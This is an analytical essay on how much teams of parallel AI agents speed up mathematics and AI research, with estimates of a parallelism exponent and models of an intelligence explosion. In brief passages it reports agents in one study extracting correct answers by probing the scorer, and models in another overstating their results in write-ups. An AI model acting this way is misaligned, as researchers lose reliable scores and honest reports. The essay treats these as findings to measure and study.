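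Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, explains that AI-written Lean code is important evidence but needs some further tests. For instance, an agent might prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. For the first Fermat proof, separate software confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Once set up, these tests take about the same effort for a team of a thousand agents as for a team of ten.

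The teams also knew from the start what would count as finished. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says the agents' proof reveals nothing new about mathematics (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). The proof is therefore a better test of coordination than of discovery, because the agents had to work out many details but didn't have to decide which theorem was worth proving.

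The Navier–Stokes run meets these conditions only partly. Its goal was fixed, but nobody knew how to reach it, so the proof could not be divided into statements in advance. The Lean version came last and took another 17 hours. During the search, the agents could run code and presumably criticised one another's arguments, which is closer to how researchers work. This run is the best evidence that a very large team can contribute to something new, but there is less information about what most of the team did than for any other run.

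All these cases are successes that companies chose to publish. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem and reported a solution to one, although it moved agents away from the others along the way. The failure rate for a thousand agents on problems that seem to meet the conditions is unknown.

### How far AI research meets the conditions

Some AI research closely resembles these projects. If a team has to speed up a hundred routines in a training program without changing their results, each agent can work on one routine, check that its output is unchanged and measure its speed. Translating code to run on a new kind of chip can be divided in a similar way. Large teams should do well at such engineering if they have enough chips to run the tests.

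Improving the training script as a whole is less suitable. The goal is fixed and a computer can measure the result, but each check requires an hour on a chip rather than a quick calculation. If each of the 29,500 theorems in the first Fermat proof had needed a one-hour training run to check, a thousand chips would have taken 29.5 hours to check them all once, longer than the entire second run. Some checks would also need repeating because training results vary by chance.

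Improvements to the script combine less reliably than theorems, which remain true when an agent uses them together, so each important combination of changes needs another hour-long run.

Choosing what to investigate is even less like a formal proof. A laboratory may want a model that learns from less data or behaves safely in unfamiliar situations, but researchers must first decide which experiments would count as progress. A convenient measure can make the problem easy to divide while leaving out what they care about. For example, agents could raise a safety score without making the model safer outside the test.

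How much a laboratory gains from large teams therefore depends on how much of its work resembles engineering that is easy to test. If half of it did, then by Amdahl's law even thousands of agents could at most double the laboratory's speed.

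## Parallel agents on machine learning research

Researchers have run teams of five to twelve agents on machine learning research. Some teams scored far higher than human researchers, but the main results include no single-agent run on the same problem, so neither a speed-up nor λ can be calculated from them. They do provide evidence on how agents spread out over a research problem, whether sharing results helps, and how soon progress slows.

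### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Wen and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

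Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

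The study has no single-agent baseline. It reports each agent's progress separately, but the agents read one another's findings and could download one another's code, so none was working alone. Each agent worked for about 89 hours on average. If a lone agent would have needed all 800 hours to reach 0.97, the nine agents had no parallelism penalty. If it would have needed 400, the speed-up was 4.5 and λ was 0.68.

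The experiment also suggests a limit to the claim that thousands of such agents could compress months of research into hours. Splitting 800 hours of work among 1,000 agents gives each one 48 minutes, but a single training run in this study could take nearly two hours. At that length, an agent with six hours could do only three runs in a row, while each of the nine agents in the study had time for more than 40. A thousand agents would therefore try far more methods but have far fewer chances to learn from earlier results.

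### Sharing results and assigning directions

Wen and colleagues gave each agent on one team a different broad research direction and gave a second team no directions. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

More specific assignments did not work as well. When Claude wrote a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, many were again about self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. Agents assigned to these ideas wasted computing power on them, when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results.

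The researchers also tried several ways of sharing findings during development. Copying every finding into each agent's sandbox worked better than letting agents search a remote database, because agents came across useful results they would not have known to search for. Copying everything is practical for nine agents but probably not for a thousand.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents with a shared forum and leaderboard. The teams looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes, and a team worked for up to 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, running the agents cost at most about $960 per team, excluding the GPUs. A method's score is the percentage of the gap between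 the original model and perfect behaviour that it closes.

On average, a team overtook the best idea from experienced human researchers after 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast they would have worked with the same tools.

Chen and colleagues tested whether communication helped by removing the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The best score among the first 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each condition had only one run, and a team with a prepared literature review but no internet access scored 29.4%. Losing internet access should not raise the score by six points, so the similar drop without the forum and leaderboard could also be chance.

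The evidence on assigned directions is stronger, because Chen and colleagues ran each kind of team seven times. The teams trained a model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Some teams received no human idea, some received one idea shared by all five agents, and some received a different idea for each agent. Neither kind of guidance improved the results, and the teams without guidance did slightly better.

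Giving the agents different starting ideas made their methods more varied only briefly. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured their variety in bits, where 0 means all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means they are spread evenly over all eight. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one shared idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and variety later fell to about 0.4 bits in all the teams, which is equivalent to taking 92% of methods from one family and 8% from another.

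The two studies may disagree because their agents received different guidance. Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions, while Chen and colleagues assigned specific ideas and let agents abandon them if something else clearly worked better. Agents that can see a leaderboard have a good reason to switch to the leading approach. Convergence may do little harm on these problems, since Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the variety of a team's methods and its performance.

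Across the ten behaviours, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, so comparing scores at a fixed deadline can hide a large speed-up. If one team worked four times as fast as another and both followed this pattern, the faster team would finish with a score only 25% higher. The forum result, if real, might therefore represent a large saving of time, because 17.1% is less than 80% of 23.3%.

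### Twelve agents for a week

Chen and colleagues also ran two teams of twelve agents for seven days on larger models, with eight H100 GPUs for each agent. Each team had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. The table shows the best acceptable score each team had reached by a given time.

| Time | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 day | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| 3 days | 18.3% | 38.7% |
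| 7 days | 21.6% | 38.7% |

The team working on the Qwen model found its best method 80 hours before the end. It then submitted another 112 solutions, none of them better, using 960 agent-hours and up to 7,680 GPU-hours.

This plateau may reflect the task's rules rather than poor coordination. Twelve of the team's solutions scored higher than its best acceptable one, but all of them made the model refuse harmless requests more often, which the rules did not allow. A lone agent might have reached the same limit. A comparison of team sizes therefore needs a target score well below the plateau, or it will mostly measure how hard the problem becomes near that limit.

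### Karpathy's nanochat experiments

Andrej Karpathy, the AI researcher who created autoresearch, has tried both a single agent and a team on nanochat, his project for training small language models. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, one agent with one H100 GPU ran 126 experiments overnight and reduced the model's prediction error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text. The improvements also worked on a larger model, where they helped cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

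In his team experiment, Karpathy gave four Claude agents and four Codex agents a GPU each. Their task was to remove the logit softcap, a limit on the size of the model's output scores, without making the model worse. He organised them in several ways, including as solo researchers. *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* concludes that running the agents in parallel worked, but their scientific judgement was not yet good enough.

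The overnight run is not a baseline for this team because the tasks were different. Eight agents working at the lone agent's pace could run about 1,000 experiments in a night, but each would still have time for only 126 consecutive experiments. The original autoresearch system follows a single path of improvements. In posts quoted by Fortune, Karpathy wrote that future versions should resemble a research community rather than a single PhD student, with many agents working together and the best ideas carried over to larger models.

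The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, would also suit a comparison of team sizes, but there appears to be no published team attempt with a matching single-agent run. In October 2024, a single idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the contest record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. A larger team would help with this kind of progress only if it made such ideas more likely.

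### Agent use at OpenAI

AI companies already run many agents at once, though mostly for different researchers with separate tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. In June, agents' total working time had only just passed that of people. By October, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

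The agents also completed a larger share of tasks without human intervention. In a second report, from November, OpenAI estimated that this share had risen since March from 23% to 46% for delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may not explain all of this increase, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Success varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models.

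At a success rate of 46%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. But copies that fail for the same reason would do much worse, and someone would have to recognise the successful attempt. If a project instead needed five such tasks in a row and their failures were independent, agents would finish it unaided only 2% of the time. In practice, researchers step in. They did so at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's September report. The researcher then acts as the lead of a small team, and their attention limits how many agents they can use well.

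Comparing the growth in agent use with the growth in experiments may not be a reliable way to estimate the parallelism penalty. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures agent use by what it would cost at public prices. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. If agent use has grown much faster than experiments, the additional agents might seem to be getting in one another's way.

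But experiments also need chips, and a shortage of chips can look like poor coordination. If a researcher already using all their chips went from one agent to ten but got only twice as many chips, they could at most double the number of same-sized experiments, even with perfect coordination. OpenAI's computing power grew substantially over the period, so some of the additional experiments may not be due to agents.

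Agents also do much work that isn't counted as an experiment, such as writing code, watching training runs and fixing faults. They may use more tokens because their tasks are harder, and one well-designed experiment can be more useful than several poor ones. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues that OpenAI's data shows AI self-improvement is still weak. Even if that is right, the data cannot show how much of the weakness comes from coordination.

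Measures of progress would be more useful than counts of experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this acceleration. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment and does not separate the effects of better models, more agents and how people use them.

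### What one agent can do

The value of many copies depends first on what one copy can do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and did not fully solve the task.

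Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the results and rejected both. An article on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, points out that most tests of research agents use narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. Anthropic's two studies used tasks of this kind, because the agents always had a score to improve.

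Running more copies could make up for a low success rate if their attempts vary enough that a few are much better than the rest. But the developer would still have to find the best attempt without relying on the agents' own reports, because the models' write-ups overstated their results in Epoch AI's test.

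## Estimating the penalty from multi-agent experiments

A study can estimate λ if it includes two sets of runs on the same task. In the first set, a single agent gets larger and larger token budgets, which shows how many tokens it needs to reach a given score. In the second, teams of several sizes attempt the task. Researchers can then find how many tokens the single agent would need to match each team's score and compare that number with how many tokens each team member used.

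### From scores to an exponent

The task should have a continuous score, such as the number of minutes by which an agent shortens a training run. A single task that agents either pass or fail says too little, though the share of tasks solved can serve as a score if there are many of them. The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Run one agent with several token budgets and plot its score against tokens.
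2. Run teams of several sizes, with the same budget for every agent, and record each team's score.
3. Read off the single-agent curve how many tokens one agent needs for that score.
4. Divide this by the tokens each team member used. The result is the speed-up, provided that all agents produce tokens at the same rate.
5. Plot the logarithm of the speed-up against the logarithm of the team size and fit a straight line. Its slope is λ.

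In the invented example below, one agent scores 30 points with a million tokens and gains 10 points each time its budget doubles. Every team member gets a million tokens.

| Agents | Total tokens | Score | Tokens one agent needs for this score | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 30 | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 | 4 million | 40 | 2 million | 2 |
| 16 | 16 million | 50 | 4 million | 4 |
| 64 | 64 million | 60 | 8 million | 8 |

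The speed-up doubles each time the team quadruples, so λ is log 2/log 4, or 0.5. The team of 4 uses twice as many tokens in total as one agent would, and the team of 64 uses eight times as many. In general, a team of N agents uses N^(1−λ) times the single agent's tokens.

Real data rarely lie on one line. If teams of two, four and eight agents had speed-ups of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.6 over a single agent, λ would be 0.46 when comparing eight agents with one, but 0.69 when comparing eight with two. The difference comes from the fixed overhead of working as a team, such as dividing up the task, which the pair already has. The first estimate is the one needed to decide whether to use a team, while the second applies to enlarging an existing team.

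Token counts also omit the time agents spend waiting, such as for a test server or a slow teammate. A speed-up calculated from tokens will therefore be too high for teams that do a lot of waiting.

### Toby Ord's estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord used a comparison of this kind in his 2026 post *Swarm Scaling*. He treats teams as a form of inference scaling, which means getting better results from a finished model by letting it use more computing power. As Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports, Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. A speed-up of 2 from four agents gives

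λ = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5.

Ord also estimates that making a team ten times as large helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This implies a λ between log₁₀ 3 and log₁₀ 5, or about 0.48 to 0.70. Greenblatt's median of 0.55 and the 0.6 in Forethought's model both fall within this range, although they describe whole laboratories. Ord had hoped for a lower value because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

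Going from one agent to a thousand takes three tenfold increases, so by Ord's range a thousand agents would be worth 3³ to 5³, or 27 to 125, times the tokens. This extrapolation is unreliable, mainly because it assumes that a power law holds up to a thousand agents. Amdahl's law fits the four-agent result equally well, but would limit a team of any size to a speed-up of 3. Ord's figure of three to five for a tenfold increase is not evidence for the power law over Amdahl's law, because Ord calculates it as 10^λ, which assumes the power law.

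Small measurement errors also become large when extrapolated to many more agents. If the true speed-up of the four agents were between 1.5 and 2.5, λ would be between 0.29 and 0.66, and a thousand agents would be worth between 7.5 and 96 times the tokens. If the experiment used a thousand agents, an error of 25% in either direction around a speed-up of 32 would leave λ between 0.46 and 0.53.

The task also has to be large enough. With a speed-up of 125, a job that takes one agent two hours would be finished in under a minute, which is barely enough time for most agents to read their instructions. A developer would give a thousand agents a much longer job, and λ may well be different for long jobs.

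### Naam's case for fast saturation

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much less hopeful conclusion from multi-agent experiments. He agrees with Ord that teams are useful for speed but doubts that they add much intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that gains in intelligence often shrink very quickly as teams grow and may stop altogether. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds a much better way to divide such problems among agents.

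Two charts summarise his evidence by comparing the gains from extra agents in experiments with the gains assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. The first chart covers up to 100 agents and the second up to a billion. The second scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. At a billion agents, the curves from the models are orders of magnitude above those from the experiments.

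The apparent size of such a gap depends on what the vertical axis measures. The invented teams above gain 10 points with every fourfold increase in size. If the score had no maximum, it would rise on Naam's scale by one unit between one agent and ten, by two units between one and a hundred, and by nine units between one and a billion. The same teams' speed-up would rise on that scale by 4.2 units between one agent and a hundred, and by about 14,600 between one and a billion. Both curves describe the same agents with the same λ of 0.5. If Naam's charts compare scores from experiments with speed-ups from growth models, this difference in measures could explain much of the gap between them.

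The algebra is short. Suppose one agent with t tokens scores a + b log t. A team of N agents with t tokens each does as well as one agent with N^λ times as many, so it scores

a + b log t + bλ log N.

The score rises only with the logarithm of team size, so its curve flattens even though the speed-up follows a power law, which never flattens. A flattening score is therefore not evidence that λ is falling.

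With real saturation, the 64 agents in the example would score 50, the same as the 16. The larger team would then be worth no more single-agent tokens than the smaller one, and λ between those two sizes would be zero. To detect this, researchers need to know that a single agent can score above 50 with more tokens. If it can't, 50 may be the highest score the task allows.

But Naam's argument does not depend only on how he scaled his charts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described a scaling relationship in which halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If an agent's tokens followed the same relationship and λ were 0.5, using a thousand agents would be equivalent to giving one agent 32 times the tokens, which would reduce errors by only 16%. Halving the errors would take a trillion agents. The factor of 32 would matter to a laboratory with a long list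 of problems that one agent could solve in a month. But if a laboratory were waiting for one insight that no agent comes close to, the relevant figure would be the 16%, and more copies would hardly help.

Naam also repeats a comparison from his earlier essay on OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Treating tokens as agents and experiments as progress would give a λ of about 0.1, but a shortage of chips could explain the gap just as well as poor coordination. Naam wants more experimental data and expects to revise his conclusions. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that the limits of teams matter much while the models keep improving steadily.

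### Better than separate attempts

Some experiments seem to contradict Naam, at least for small teams. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* reports that a team could reliably solve a task that no single agent could. It also compared four communicating agents with the best of four independent ones on two tasks with continuous scores. On a puzzle about packing shapes made of joined squares, Opus 4.6 teams scored 0.922 and the independent agents 0.893, while the best previously known score was 0.894. The other task was to write the smallest possible program that accurately recognises handwritten digits. A team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution.

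The packing result is another example of how measuring gains in points can mislead. An improvement of 3% looks minor, but it was enough to beat a record that the independent agents had narrowly failed to match. A single agent could need many more tokens to achieve the same gain.

Neither result gives a value of λ, because the baseline is the best of several separate runs and not one longer run. The same problem affects the paper's comparison on a set of games, where five communicating agents did as well as 33 independent ones. Treating 33 as the speed-up would give a λ of log 33/log 5, or 2.2, which would mean that five agents working for one hour achieve far more than one agent working for five hours. This overestimates the speed-up, because separate attempts each start from nothing and so use tokens inefficiently. If the best of 33 attempts only matched one agent with twice the usual budget,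 the team's speed-up would be 2 and λ would be 0.43. If it matched one agent with five times the budget, λ would be 1.

The paper also warns that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited. λ may therefore vary with the compute budget, even for teams of the same size. With a small budget, agents use some of their compute to communicate before they have found anything worth sharing, and an experiment that ends early will miss most of the benefit of communication.

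### Extra spending mistaken for teamwork

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026) says that "adding agents changes the agent's context, the budget, and in turn the complexity" of a system. The change in budget is the easiest to overlook. An early example is Anthropic's research system from June 2025, which used Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, and scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test.

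Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain could therefore be due to the extra tokens, and a single agent given four times as many tokens might have done nearly as well.

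If ten agents only matched one agent that used the same total number of tokens, this would undermine a claim that teamwork makes agents more capable, but it would not imply a large parallelism penalty. The ten agents would finish in a tenth of the time, so λ would be 1. The ratio of the scores does not measure the speed-up. Anthropic's team scored 1.9 times as high as the single agent, but it might have been three or ten times as fast, and only a single-agent curve could show which.

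### Scores near their maximum

A small error in the team's score becomes a large error in tokens where the single-agent curve is nearly flat. In the invented example, the curve rises by 10 points per doubling, so a 3-point error in the four-agent team's score would put λ between 0.35 and 0.65, which is still informative. Near the maximum, where the curve might rise by only 2 points per doubling, the same error would put λ anywhere between −0.25 and 1.25.

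The method fails completely at the maximum score. If a single agent and a team both solve every problem, the team may look useless because it scored no higher, even if it finished in a tenth of the time.

Chance is another source of error, so researchers need several runs for each team size. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates the search for a better way to train a model as a network of trial steps, each modifying one or more earlier steps. Chai fitted the network's shape to two real searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator. On a scale where 1 is a very good final result, the best recipe in a typical simulated search scores 0.83, but about one search in six reaches 0.95. With one run per team size, an experimenter could easily mistake a lucky starting direction for the benefit of a larger team.

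### Difficulty that rises with progress

Research gets harder as it advances, and a team that works faster reaches the hard part sooner. In Chai's simulation, about five in six changes near the start improve on the recipe they modify, compared with about one in three at the deepest level. The deepest steps also take ten times as long as the first, so the number of improvements per hour of work falls more than tenfold over a search.

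Comparing what a team and a single agent achieve in the same week mixes the parallelism penalty with the increasing difficulty of further improvements. Suppose that in one week a single agent shortens a training run by three minutes and a team of ten shortens it by five. The team has made 1.7 times as much progress, which would give a λ of 0.22. But if the single agent needs four weeks to reach five minutes, the speed-up is 4 and λ is 0.60. The lower figure counts the difficulty of the later improvements as part of the penalty, so the method instead compares how long the team and the single agent take to reach the same score.

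The estimate of λ also depends on how runs are scored, and forecasts of research progress should use the λ based on the best result found. Chai scores each simulated run by that measure and by the share of steps finished. A typical search has 723 steps arranged in 17 layers, and agents can finish many of the shallow steps in parallel. But in the real search for a language-model recipe, the best result lay 94% of the way down, so a team that spread out over the shallow steps would finish a large share of them and still be far from the best recipe.

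### Untuned harnesses and long contexts

An estimate of λ depends on both the model and the harness. Programmers have spent years improving harnesses for single agents, while many multi-agent experiments use a team harness built just for that experiment. Such experiments probably underestimate what the same model could do in a well-organised team. Cursor's redesign, for example, cut merge conflicts from over 70,000 to under 1,000 with the same model.

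Models have mostly learned to work alone. Kashif and colleagues want to train small models to communicate in teams, and their first example takes about five hours on two chips and costs roughly $50. If training at this scale helped much, current estimates of λ would soon be out of date. Trammell thinks making copies less alike could also help. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, and he expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI researchers more diverse than human ones.

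Another bias arises because single-agent curves usually stop before the context window is full (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol), as Ord points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. An agent that works for longer has to compress its earlier reasoning into a summary, and Ord guesses that its score would then rise more slowly. If so, a single agent would need more tokens to match a team than the existing curve predicts, and the team's speed-up on very long projects would be higher than estimated.

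Ord is not sure how much difference this makes. Ten agents with 900,000 tokens each cannot read one another's full reasoning either, so they have to exchange summaries, which may lose about as much information as a single agent loses by summarising its own work. But teams already lose information this way in the short runs that provide the data, whereas single agents do not, so the correction probably favours teams. It matters for forecasts because research projects can take many millions of tokens.

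### Comparing different generations of model

The single agent and the team must use the same model. Suppose an old model needs 100 hours for a task, a new one needs 40, and ten agents running the new one need 10. The speed-up is 4 and λ is 0.60. Using the old model's time as the baseline would give a speed-up of 10 and wrongly imply that the team had no penalty. Comparing the two Fermat runs risks the same mistake, because Anthropic changed both the model and the number of agents.

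Anthropic reported that upgrading its 2025 research system from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. If λ is 0.5, matching a doubled budget takes four agents, so the upgrade helped more than running four copies of the older model would have.

Even a careful estimate may not carry over to the next model. Pairs of more capable models lost less when Sun and colleagues split puzzles between two agents, which suggests that λ may rise as models improve. But a better model also makes a single agent faster, so tasks that once occupied a team may become too short to be worth dividing. Only repeating the experiment with each new model could show which effect is stronger.

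### Trammell's proposed experiment

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of a NanoGPT model more efficient, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. The aim is to separate the diminishing returns to parallel research from the growing difficulty of further progress. The results should show at what population size extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead. Repeating the experiment after improving the agents' harnesses and coordination tools should show how far that point moves. Trammell considers this quantity important and barely studied.

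A fixed period alone would not separate the two effects, as the example of the three-minute and five-minute improvements shows. The experiment also needs to let smaller populations run until they match the results of larger ones, which could take a long time. With a λ of 0.5, a single agent would need about 32 weeks to match what a thousand agents achieve in one week.

A quicker approach would be to run one agent until it matches ten, ten until they match a hundred, and a hundred until they match a thousand. At the same λ, the smaller population would need only about three weeks each time, and all three comparisons could run at once. Multiplying the three time ratios gives an estimate of the total speed-up if each ratio stays about the same as the target rises. The separate ratios also show whether λ falls as teams grow. If a hundred agents matched a thousand within a week, the additional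 900 would have contributed nothing.

Each agent would need its own chips, or the experiment would measure the effects of a hardware shortage instead of coordination overhead. If each had eight GPUs at $2 an hour per GPU, running a thousand agents for a week would cost about $2.7 million in chips alone. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but most university groups could not.

The design could also distinguish poor coordination from serial depth, which Trammell lists as separate bottlenecks. If the agents experimented on a smaller model that trains in a tenth of the time, each population could run many more rounds in the week. A large rise in the speed-up would suggest that the agents had been waiting for results. If the speed-up hardly changed, duplicated work and coordination overhead would be the more likely explanation.

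One drawback of NanoGPT as a test problem is that a model may remember improvements instead of discovering them, because people have competed for years to train it faster and the winning methods are public. A team could then divide a list of known methods among its members and appear to parallelize far better than it would in new research. Starting from the current record would remove most of the known improvements, but each further gain would be small, so measuring λ precisely would take many more runs.

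## The penalty in models of research growth

An experiment like the one Trammell proposes would measure λ by comparing teams of fixed size, but in models of research growth, a team's size depends on its results. The copies improve AI software, better software lets the same chips run more copies, and those copies improve the software again. The parallelism penalty applies in every round of this loop.

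### From copies to a growth equation

The usual model takes Jones's equation for economic growth and puts AI copies in place of human researchers. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how many copies of a given ability one chip can run. A laboratory with C chips then has L = C·A copies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where Ȧ is the amount by which software improves per unit of time, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Replacing L with C·A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

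Ȧ/A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β).

When software doubles, the number of copies doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, r, is greater than 1, and slows down if it is less than 1. If research input and software both grow at steady rates, r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

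Eth and Davidson's March 2025 paper for Forethought illustrates both outcomes with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of software requires two papers from one researcher, so it takes two months. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the next two take 3 and 4.5 months, even though the number of researchers doubles each time. If each requires only 1.5 times as many papers, the next two take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

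The example has no parallelism penalty, because two researchers write twice as many papers as one. With a λ of 0.5, two researchers would write only 1.41 times as many papers as one, and four would write twice as many. The doublings in the second case would then take 2, 2.1 and 2.25 months. The ideas are exactly as hard to find as before, but the penalty makes growth slow down instead of accelerating.

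### The first jump and the later trend

λ affects these forecasts at two points. When a laboratory first replaces its researchers with N times as many copies, progress immediately becomes N^λ times as fast, however hard ideas are to find. After that, the comparison between λ and β determines whether the new pace rises or falls. A laboratory could get a large jump and then slow down, or a small jump followed by a long acceleration.

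The equation also implies that each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λ), which equals 2^(λ(1/r−1)). For a given r, λ affects only how quickly the pace changes, not whether it rises or falls. A severe penalty therefore makes both an explosion and a slowdown more gradual.

Forethought's March paper leaves the penalty out of its growth curves, so they overstate both acceleration and slowdown. Without a penalty, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last if r is 3, and 35% more if r is 0.7. With a penalty of λ = 0.6, each would take 24% less time or 20% more, respectively.

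### The human λ inside estimates of r

The ratio of λ to β, r, is easier to estimate from historical data than either value alone. If software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of software. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of research input gives r.

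Forethought's March paper collects estimates made this way. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements these figures miss, Forethought suggests 1 to 4 for AI software, then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips in its scenario stay fixed.

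Forethought's August 2025 paper, by Davidson and Houlden, reaches a median of 1.2 in five steps from the image recognition figure:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
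| Researchers no longer get larger computers that suit new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can automate the research | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment is still under discussion. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, so part of past progress may have depended on growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this weakens the case for an explosion, but probably only slightly, based on his guess about how AI companies measure their progress.

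None of the five adjustments allows for a difference between people and copies in how well they work in parallel. The starting estimate comes from a period when people did the research, so it contains their λ. If copies have a different one, the estimate needs a further correction:

r for copies = r from history × (λ for copies / λ for people).

If copies had half the λ of people, an r of 1.4 would become 0.7. If copies work in parallel better than people do, r could instead be higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the assumption openly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They combine people, automated researchers and computing power for experiments into one measure of effort, so that they can use data on human research to predict the effect of AI research.

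Davidson and Houlden discuss a related objection in an appendix. Their simulations draw r and λ, the parameter for the parallelism penalty, separately, so a run with a higher λ automatically has a higher β. They defend this by arguing that the best evidence concerns r, and that a higher λ fits that evidence only if β is higher too. This defence is sound when λ is uncertain but the same for people and copies, but not when λ differs between them, because ideas do not become harder to find when copies start looking for them.

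### One laboratory with three values of λ

Suppose a laboratory whose software has been doubling every three months replaces each researcher with 1,000 copies that have the same ability and think at human speed. The other values are the August paper's medians: λ is 0.6 for people, β is 0.25, and labour has an additional exponent of 0.5 because the supply of chips is fixed. The initial speed-up is 1,000^(0.5λ), and r is 0.5λ/β.

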